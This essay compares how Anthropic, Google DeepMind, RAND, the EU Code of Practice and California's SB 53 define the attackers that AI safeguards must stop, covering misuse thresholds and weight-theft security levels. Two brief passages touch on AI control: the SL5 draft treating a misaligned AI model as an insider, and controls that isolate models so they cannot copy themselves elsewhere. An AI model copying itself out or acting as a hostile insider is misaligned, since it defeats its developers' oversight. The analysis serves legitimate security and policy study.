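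The threshold for more capable attackers changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". This wording probably dates from the February rewrite, since Anthropic's notes on version 3.1 do not mention changing it. Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.3, on 26 May. The notes on version 3.4 list no change to it, so the July text presumably keeps the May wording.

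| Part of the claim | CBRN-4 in version 2.2 (May 2025) | Novel weapons in version 3.1 (April 2026) | Novel weapons in version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | A well-resourced team |
| Skill | Equivalent to biologists at the start of a post-doctoral career | "expert-backed" | Support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
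| Money | Missing | Missing | Millions of dollars, as an example |
| Time | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Minimum harm | Missing | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
| Baseline | The world in 2023 | Missing | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Measure | Substantial uplift, such as approximating a world-class state bioweapons team | Significant help | Able to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists |

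Anthropic's attacker may have changed less than the labels suggest, from a "moderately resourced" programme in 2025 to a "well-resourced" team in 2026. The 2025 team has the skills of entry-level PhD biologists, and the 2026 team has the support of recent PhDs, so their expertise may be much the same. The main difference could be funding, but the older versions do not specify how much money the attackers had.

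Neither the April threshold nor the July threshold is stricter in every case. A model that gives a team significant help in designing a new pathogen much worse than COVID-19 crosses the April threshold. If the team still needs a leading specialist for the hardest steps, the model does not cross the July threshold, because it cannot replace that specialist. A model that can replace the specialist at every step, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19, crosses the July threshold but not the April one.

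### How the wording decides the verdict

Anthropic applies these thresholds in its system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards published with its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that the model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In the sentence Zhang quotes, Anthropic gives a milder warning that a clear rule-out of the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

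The difference between "cannot" and "may soon be unable to" mattered under version 2.2 because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently below it. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined. Doubt about Opus 4.6 would also have undermined the security standard, which excluded targeted attacks by states because Anthropic assumed its models would not help states much.

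Anthropic's rewrite later that month removed the rule that a threshold counts as crossed if there is doubt. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. So even if the attacker stays the same, "not crossed" now means that Anthropic thinks the danger is absent, whereas it used to mean that Anthropic had ruled the danger out.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements seem to conflict, and the safeguards do not explain the difference, because CB-2 also concerns what a model can do without safeguards.

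Both statements can be true because uplift is a matter of degree, while CB-2 requires a particular amount of help with a particular task. In an invented example, a well-resourced team has a 10% chance of developing and spreading a novel pathogen by itself, a 30% chance with Mythos 5, and a 60% chance with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance of success, which is surely significant uplift. However, it adds only 20 of the 50 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it does not substitute for the specialist.

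The verdict is harder to justify under the April wording, which required only that a model "significantly help" such a team. Anthropic would have had to argue that the help was limited to known weapons, or that the damage would not go far beyond COVID-19. Either may be true of Mythos 5. The new wording took effect two weeks before the card appeared, and readers would want to know whether the model would have passed under the old one.

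Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September, when version 3.4 was in force, so Anthropic was answering a different question when it assessed this model than when it assessed Opus 4.6. If Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed the higher threshold, this would not show that they were equally safe, or even that both were safe against the same team.

### Learning from experience or moving the test

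Anthropic seems to have made some of these revisions because it learned from experience. When it wrote the first version, it had to set rules for systems that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". The first policy did not define a specific actor for misuse, and the second left out expert teams. Anthropic corrected both omissions, and the second correction made the policy stricter. The July definition of CB-2 also explains what "well-resourced" means, which addresses one of Zhang's complaints about the industry. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 never to change its definitions of attackers, these mistakes would still be in the policy.

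Anthropic also has the motive and the power to make its own test easier. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company. No outsider has to agree before Anthropic adopts a weaker definition of an attacker. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its definitions of attackers make sense.

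Anthropic explains some revisions better than others, and the quality of each explanation is some evidence about the revision. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research and described the case that had caused problems. AI tools might make progress much faster than it would be without them, while the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold and said why, so a reader can disagree with its reasoning. Its only explanation for the May revision of CB-2 is that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from this whether the old wording covered harmless models, missed dangerous ones, or both.

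The argument that Anthropic has weakened its definitions is strongest for insiders, where the new standard is strictly narrower and the published reasons are incomplete. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic made some parts of the definition stricter and others looser, and only results under both wordings would show which changes mattered more. Overall, the record does not show a steady weakening.

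Anthropic could publish those results without adding much to its current process. It already dates each version, publishes a marked-up comparison for most of them, and explains changes in a changelog. It would still need to apply the old and new definitions to the same model whenever the definition changes. For Mythos 5, this would mean giving a verdict under both the April and May wordings of CB-2. If both verdicts were "not crossed", the revision would have made no difference to that model. If only the May verdict were "not crossed", readers would know that the verdict depended on the revision, and Anthropic could explain why the old wording was wrong.

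This need not double the cost of testing. Much of the evidence, such as the plans participants wrote in an uplift study, could be graded against both definitions, though some new trials would be needed when the actor changes. For the insider revision, Anthropic could give the rough share of employees who moved out of scope, without naming their roles or describing the controls.

Zhang also wants developers to commit to their assumptions about the attacker before they run an evaluation, as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. A company that followed this rule could still revise its definition of the attacker after a surprising result, but the new definition would apply from the next model onwards, and the current model would still be judged by the old one. Even then, readers could not compare Mythos 5 with a competitor's model, because the competitor would have tested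 against neither of Anthropic's definitions.

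## RAND's five attacker levels for the theft of model weights

Two developers' claims about theft would be easier to compare if both graded attackers on the same scale. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) came closest to giving the field one. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and used their judgements to grade attackers and work out what protection each grade requires.

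RAND wanted a shared scale because each company's security team assesses threats independently. Some of the information behind these assessments has to stay secret, and a wrong assessment could cause harm far beyond the company.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND defines five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes a single operation rather than an organisation, so one intelligence agency might run OC4 operations against most of its targets and OC5 operations against a few.

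| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
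| OC3 (insider) | An employee with far less expertise | Not stated | Far less than the ten professionals | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

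RAND's examples of who might run such operations include many hobbyist hackers at OC1, well-known criminal groups at OC3 and many foreign intelligence agencies at OC4. The most capable states reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

Each budget covers one operation and excludes what the attacker already owns. A state that has spent years developing hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost, so the infrastructure column may matter more than the budget. The budgets also rise unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so the level numbers rank attackers but don't measure how much stronger one is than another.

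### From attacks to protections

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, from out-of-date software to armed break-ins. Its experts scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker level. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one grade of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. For each level, RAND also suggests a benchmark, a list of concrete controls that should roughly achieve this goal. As a rule, RAND put the controls against an attack vector in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that vector. It then adjusted the lists with the experts, because controls interact and some may fail.

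The third column of the table below counts the vectors that first score above 1 at each grade.

| Security level | Attacker | Newly feasible vectors | Some of the controls that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | 10 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2 | 5 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | 14 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
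| SL4 | OC4 | 8 | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1 | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

By this count, the largest step is from SL2 to SL3. Military takeover is the only attack that first becomes feasible at OC5, so SL5 differs from SL4 mainly in having to stop attackers who are better at the same kinds of attack. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

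Bribery shows how RAND matches protections to attackers. The experts scored bribery 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. This means they estimated that a lone hacker with $10,000 (OC2) had at most a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights through a bribe, while a crime syndicate (OC3) had a 60 to 80% chance. OC3 is the lowest level with a score above 1, so protections against bribery start at SL3. At that level, the company reduces the number of employees who can reach the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, and monitors how staff use it. At SL4, it also tests employees' integrity periodically, and at SL5, it supervises everyone who has physical access. Many of these controls also hinder a disgruntled employee or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

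For these scores, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, and to count an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remained. The scores therefore do not show how likely a syndicate would be to bribe its way into a company with SL3 protection.

A score of 1 doesn't mean an attack is impossible. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

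### How Google DeepMind uses the scale

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, recommends a level for each of the company's thresholds for severe risk, called Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2026).

| Capability | Recommended level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | 2+ | The people whom the model helps most are unlikely to be OC3 thieves |
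| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt and stronger security would slow innovation |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, but much of the acceleration comes from the systems around it |
| Full automation of AI research teams | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models |

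Google DeepMind added Level 2+ to RAND's scale. It supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, which may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk staff and simulated attacks. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new level as a higher bar for misuse risks.

For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind assumes that the people a model would help most have limited resources. But those people would not have to steal the weights themselves, because a crime syndicate could steal the weights and then sell them or publish them for anyone to download.

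The argument also leaves out the insiders in OC3. A disgruntled engineer may have little money and no hacking team, but RAND puts him in OC3 because of his access. Google DeepMind's extra measures against insiders partly address this objection, but they make level 2+ harder to interpret, because they target people RAND places in OC3 while the company does not claim SL3. Readers can tell that 2+ is at least as strong as SL2, but not which OC3 attackers it would stop.

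For its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced state actors might want to steal the model, but does not recommend a security level that protects against them. The recommended level thus reflects a judgement about costs as well as attackers, and someone could agree with the company about who might steal the model but still think it should pay for stronger security. Zhang recorded "well-resourced state actors" as the company's description of cyberattackers, but in version 3.1 the phrase refers to possible thieves, and the cyber threshold does not specify a user.

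Google DeepMind can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This is partly reasonable, since protecting one model achieves less if a thief can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, none has much reason to improve first. Google DeepMind says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. The review objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

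### Who else uses it

Anthropic uses RAND's scale in its recommendations to the industry but not in its own ASL-3 standard. ASL-3 differs from SL3 despite the shared number. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who would probably count among the sophisticated insiders that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in May 2025. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 as Anthropic defined it in 2025 but fail SL3.

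Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI describe the people who might misuse a model in their own words rather than with RAND's grades. This makes sense because RAND graded attackers on their ability to steal. A brilliant virologist who can't hack would be graded OC1 or below, lower than an OC4 hacking team that may know nothing about viruses. Drafts of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers cited RAND's SL3.

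### Two extensions in 2026

RAND's SL5 benchmark is a short list of measures, some of which did not yet exist in 2024. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn this list into requirements a company could build to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, national security leaders and chip providers.

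Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March with 43 controls in ten families, and was revised in June. The standard assumes attackers are state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, as RAND does for OC5. Its controls supplement *SP 800-53*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organisations already use. They focus on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies would have to start planning now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

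A company could not claim SL5 just by implementing all 43 controls, because it would also need many others, including most of those in existing high-security standards. The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, and treats a misaligned AI model as another kind of insider.

Other proposals show what defending against OC5 would require. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models, whose operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States has the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important.

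In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's scale to algorithmic insights instead of model weights. These insights are the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build better models. They reprinted the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

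The same attacker can be much more dangerous when the target is an insight, because an employee can give away a valuable training method in a short conversation, whereas model weights are enormous files. The experts rated threats from human intelligence, which include bribing staff and coaxing information out of them, as highly feasible even for OC1. For weights, RAND's experts had given every human-intelligence vector the lowest score at that level. The main defence for insights is instead to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important technique.

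A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a company that makes a claim about its security has to state what it is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a common vocabulary for attackers but leave each organisation to choose what to protect and which attacker to defend against.

### When two companies both claim SL3

Two companies could honestly claim SL3 on different grounds. One might follow RAND's SL3 benchmark and pay an elite outside team to attack its systems. The other might adopt the goal of SL3, choose its own controls, and rely on its security staff to judge whether those controls are good enough.

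The shared label is still much clearer than a promise to stop "sophisticated actors". Both companies claim to keep out ten professionals with several months and $1 million, as well as their own disgruntled employees. Readers can also rank a claim of SL3 below a claim of SL4, if they believe both, because each grade of attacker includes the abilities of the grades below it.

However, the label doesn't show that either company would succeed. Google DeepMind explicitly adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the controls in the benchmarks, and defends this by quoting RAND's caution that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND wanted security teams to adapt the controls to their own systems. A fixed list can give false comfort, because a company might implement nearly every control on it and forget a less secure copy of the weights on another server.

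RAND's experts largely agreed on which controls are enough for SL1 and SL2, but differed over details of SL3. At the higher levels, some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of employees, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Two companies that consulted different experts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same controls are enough.

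Direct testing could settle some of these disagreements, but it gets expensive quickly. Suppose a company hires red teams, friendly attackers who probe its defences, and gives each team the people, time and money of OC3. One failed attack proves little, since a system that half of all such teams could break into would survive a single test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in five would succeed, the company would need 14 independent teams to fail in a row:

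$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044 < 0.05.$$

This would cost up to $14 million, at up to $1 million a team. The same test would cost up to $140 million at OC4 and $14 billion at OC5, and nobody could hire red teams with secret expertise years ahead of the public. The calculation also holds only if the teams resemble real thieves and the defences stay the same, but a company would surely fix whatever weaknesses the teams found.

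Companies can get useful evidence more cheaply by testing one part at a time, for example by giving a red team an employee's account and asking it to copy the weights. But someone has to judge whether the parts together meet SL3, and claims to meet higher levels depend more on that judgement. Readers would want to know who made the judgement, what the red teams could do, and which weaknesses remained.

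Companies have good reason not to publish all of this, because thieves could use it. An outside auditor could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only a verdict. In a separate study of security rules in sectors including nuclear, chemicals and health care, RAND concluded that an effective regime needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. A shared scale of attackers helps with the requirements, but does not specify who checks compliance or what happens to a company that fails.

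### Attackers who don't fit the scale

RAND's five levels combine an attacker's money, skill, numbers, access and infrastructure into one scale, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. The levels form an order because RAND defined them that way, but real attackers can be strong in one respect and weak in another.

A disgruntled researcher may be worse at hacking than the lone professional in OC2, but has access that the professional lacks. RAND put insiders in the same grade as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about as much. The controls only partly overlap, so SL3 requires both sets. A company that could stop every crime syndicate but not a dishonest employee would not reach SL3, and RAND's scale would not distinguish it from one that barely reached SL2. This may be why Google DeepMind added level 2+.

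Some attackers don't fit any one level. For example, a rival company might hire five good hackers for several months and give them $20 million, mostly for bribes. The team would resemble OC3 in size and duration, but its budget would exceed the limit for OC4, so only OC5 would cover it in every respect. A developer that prepared for OC5 would need protection that RAND thought unachievable in 2024. If it prepared for OC3 instead, as the closest match, it would have controls against bribery, but it might have designed them for bribes of thousands of dollars rather than millions.

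RAND advises readers to find the grade that fits best and then adjust their protections where the attacker differs. This is sensible for a security team, which can give the rival company's bribes special attention, but less helpful to an outsider who sees only "SL3" and doesn't know what the team adjusted. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes instead. A developer could then record the rival's large budget and small team accurately, but would no longer have a single grade to use in choosing which protections to build.

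## European and American rules on who names the attacker

A law could name an attacker whom every developer must keep out. The European Union has come close to doing so in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, while California and New York have let developers choose which attackers to defend against.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models, such as help with CBRN weapons or large cyberattacks. By default, this duty covers models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what companies must do and that the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks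 from advanced technology, explains that companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, producing three drafts before the final text of July 2025. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

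### From SL3 to a written definition

Drafts of the code cited RAND's SL3, the security level that should stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a policy for an imaginary developer based mainly on the third draft from March 2025, illustrates what this could have meant in practice. The developer promises to meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals", and to reach SL4 or better before it develops a model that could automate much of AI research. METR adds that nobody has yet developed the measures SL4 would need. It also warns that the code does not prescribe the example's wording for protections, so the example is only indirect evidence of what the draft required.

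The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text, which no longer sets SL3 as a minimum. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors it intends its protections to stop. The drafters appear to have replaced a required adversary with one that each developer chooses.

Measure 6.1 requires the threat actors to include "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. It defines non-state external threats almost exactly as RAND defines the ten professionals of OC3, except that the budget is up to €1 million instead of $1 million. The glossary's examples of insiders include a senior member of the research team, which is also RAND's example of an insider at OC3.

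A signatory can therefore add attackers to this list but cannot remove any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the code with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which excluded every insider with access to the systems that process model weights. A signatory that protected its weights only to that standard would not meet Measure 6.1. Google DeepMind's level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, matches the two groups in Measure 6.1 fairly closely. The company may have designed it with the code in mind, though this is a guess.

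The code is looser than SL3 about how well the protection has to work. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, whereas the code requires signatories to implement "appropriate" measures to meet their goal and sets no success rate for them. A company whose defences stop 95% of attacks by a team of ten professionals and one whose defences stop 60% could both say that they had defended themselves against the attacker in the glossary.

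The code also sets no point at which a company must defend itself against states. Besides the two required groups, the Security Goal has to cover "other expected threat actors", and the signatory decides whom it expects. The signatory must take into account its models' current and likely future capabilities, so a company close to automating AI research would struggle to argue that no intelligence agency is interested.

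### Controls and an exemption

Appendix 4 of the code lists security controls and the purpose of each. For example, a company keeps a register of every device that stores its weights, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and checks at least every six months who has access to them. It guards against insiders by running background checks, training staff to recognise threats, and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. If a control doesn't suit a company's systems, the company may use another that achieves the same purpose.

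The list of controls in Appendix 4 does not match any one of RAND's levels. It includes periodic tests of employees' integrity, which RAND introduces only at SL4, but omits the two independent layers of security that RAND adds at SL3. A company could therefore implement every control on the list without reaching SL3.

Under Measure 7.3, signatories should describe their Security Goal and controls in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. They should also justify any substitutes and say how far the controls align with international standards or other guidance. The measure gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of such guidance. A signatory can still report that it meets SL3, or it can refer to a different standard.

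These security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But a company's model might be worse than the best downloadable model at programming and mathematics and better at planning virology experiments. It would look exempt on an average of many tests, even though it would be the model a bioweapons team most wanted to steal. Signatories are supposed to interpret the code's provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and this counts against using an average. However, a company that wanted the exemption could probably still find a set of tests to support it.

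The exemption also makes each developer's duties depend on what others release. If one company releases the world's strongest model for download, every company with a weaker model can stop meeting the security commitment, even though the same thieves are still interested in whatever those weaker models do best.

### Misuse has no required attacker

The code has no equivalent of the ten professionals for people who misuse a model. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk for each of the main dangers, based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories then add a safety margin, for example because their tests may have missed some of what the model can do. They do not have to say who would be using the model at each tier.

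The code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It describes the CBRN and cyber risks as including both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and increasing the harm those actors can do. Lower barriers mostly help novices, while experts are better able to use a model to increase the harm. A careful signatory would consider both groups, but it could describe both in its risk scenarios and then define its tiers around only one.

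In METR's example framework, the CBRN tier concerns non-experts seeking chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. Developers can choose to add a tier, suggested in a bracketed note, for models that bring experts up to the level of leading state programmes. The cyber tier involves no user and covers models that can carry out attacks as sophisticated as those of states, without help and at no more than the cost of human experts.

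The choice of attacker also affects how companies test their models. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the signatory's risk scenario. Since the signatory writes the scenario, it also sets the level its testers must match. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares this rule with what companies report, mentions CBRN tests in which Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five attempts at each task. Five attempts may be too few to represent a well-resourced team.

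This gap may exist because the drafters could borrow RAND's definition of the attacker for theft but had no comparable scale for misuse.

### Why the drafters dropped the label

In their statement on the final text, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They do not connect either to RAND's levels, so what follows is partly inference.

Pressure from companies is an obvious explanation, but *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, does not object to any particular attacker. It responds to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and objects to detailed rules for protecting stored weights, calling the security requirements "overly prescriptive" and asking for "more risk-based and outcome-oriented" ones. The final code partly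 meets this request by letting signatories replace the listed controls with others. The paper even recommends that the code defer to technical standards where possible, including NIST's *SP 800-53*.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a response in the same register, calls for many cuts, including to mandatory outside assessment and fixed qualifications for evaluators. It does not mention RAND's levels or the security goal. The drafters also rejected some of its requests. For example, they kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that everyone must assess. These two papers are a very small sample, since the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft alone, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

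A legal or drafting motive seems at least as likely. With the attacker defined in the code's own glossary, the rule no longer depends on a report by a private American organisation, which could revise its levels without consulting the EU. In their principles for the third draft, the chairs also favour specific measures and warn against unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". "SL3" is arguably such a proxy, whereas ten professionals with €1 million describes the attacker directly. This motive would also explain why the drafters removed the label but kept the attacker. If companies had persuaded them that a common attacker was a bad idea, they would probably have removed that description too.

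### Proportionality and innovation

In the third draft, the chairs define a proportionate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose and does not impose an excessive burden. By this definition, a company shouldn't have to pay for protection against a crime syndicate if the model would be of little use to one. A small company would feel the cost most, and might have to spend money on guards and secure hardware instead of testing.

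This is a good reason to exempt some models from strong protection, but a weaker reason to let each company choose which attacker to defend against, because a syndicate is just as skilled when it targets a start-up. The final code largely reflects this distinction. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows small companies to comply in simpler ways and lets all signatories phase in controls as their models become more capable. But its definition of the outside attacker is the same for everyone.

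Proportionality can also favour stricter rules. The chairs wrote in the third draft that measures should be more stringent where the risk of severe harm is high or uncertain, and the final code includes a precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. A company that does not know whether its model would help experts build a weapon could not use this principle to justify testing only novices.

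One argument against detailed rules is that they would hold back innovation by freezing security and testing at the practices of 2025. For example, the position paper on the second draft argues that a proposal for developers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours could discourage them from automating the work. Samwald and colleagues accept the general point and want the field to recognise more efficient alternative methods that produce "equal or superior safety or security outcomes".

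However, to judge whether two methods achieve equal outcomes, one must know which attacker they are meant to stop. A new way of isolating weights may work as well as the listed controls against hobbyists but much worse against ten professionals. If companies could choose the attacker as well as the method, they could make almost any cheap alternative look equal by choosing a weaker attacker. Using the same attacker definition for every company therefore makes it easier to let companies choose their own methods.

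The code defines its attacker by numbers of people, months and euros. Ten professionals can do more each year as their tools improve, so the definition stays current as long as companies assess what such a team could do today. It would become outdated if companies kept testing against the methods of 2025, or if serious attackers came to have much larger budgets. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

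Another objection is that a developer knows its own customers better than a regulator does. In a response to the third draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared the code to safety standards for car engines, which spare regulators from having to certify each car model that uses the same engine. The comparison suggests the reply that other companies build thousands of applications on a general-purpose model, so its developer knows only some of its eventual users. This reply is less convincing for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to customers it has vetted.

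### What the AI Office can compare

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can request information, seek access to a model, and order a recall. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports. They can redact the reports only where national security law requires it. The reports include all relevant test results, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories can remove sensitive details from these summaries.

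If one signatory, Alpha, has a Security Goal that covers only the attackers that the code requires, and another, Beta, also covers foreign intelligence agencies, the AI Office can rank the two goals because Beta's includes everything in Alpha's. It can also compare their security control by control, since both companies must explain where they departed from Appendix 4. But it cannot tell from the goals whose weights are safer, because Beta may have done less to protect its weights despite promising more. Neither company has to estimate how likely its defences are to hold. Reports from outside security reviews would help, and signatories must include any that they have, subject to confidentiality, but the code requires such reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate.

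Misuse risk is harder to compare across companies. Suppose Alpha defines its highest biology tier around a science graduate and reports that its model has not reached that tier, while Beta defines its highest tier around experienced virologists and reports that its model has reached it. The AI Office can check whether each company tested properly for the user it chose. But like any reader of the two reports, it cannot tell whether the models differ or only the assumed users do.

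The companies' own risk estimates may not help either. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them give a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". If Alpha writes "moderate" and Beta writes "1–3% a year", the AI Office would have to ask Alpha what it meant before comparing the two estimates.

With access to both models, the AI Office could run a common test, giving the same tasks to the same kinds of user, although the code does not require one. This would need skilled staff. In their statement, the chairs called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. The office could instead ask Alpha for any evidence about expert users and Beta for any evidence about graduates, which would take less work.

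### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, takes account of national and international standards, and uses outside parties to assess risks and protections. The developer chooses the thresholds and the standards, and the law does not require an independent audit.

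SB 53 defines the harm much more precisely than the attacker. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model can cause such an incident by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, a phrase that specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it. The law supplies part of a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models. Developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft by "internal or external parties", which could mean anyone from an employee to an intelligence agency.

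OpenAI's newer framework uses the same figures, so a company can evidently adopt a legal definition quite quickly. If California had also defined a novice or a well-resourced group, companies might have adopted those definitions too, and readers could have compared their frameworks.

SB 53 may discourage companies from describing their attackers precisely. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If a company promises to keep out ten professionals with a budget of $1 million, an investigator can ask for evidence about that attacker. A promise to keep out "sophisticated actors" lets the company argue afterwards about who counts as sophisticated. A company that wants to limit its legal risk would choose the vaguer promise, even if its security is excellent.

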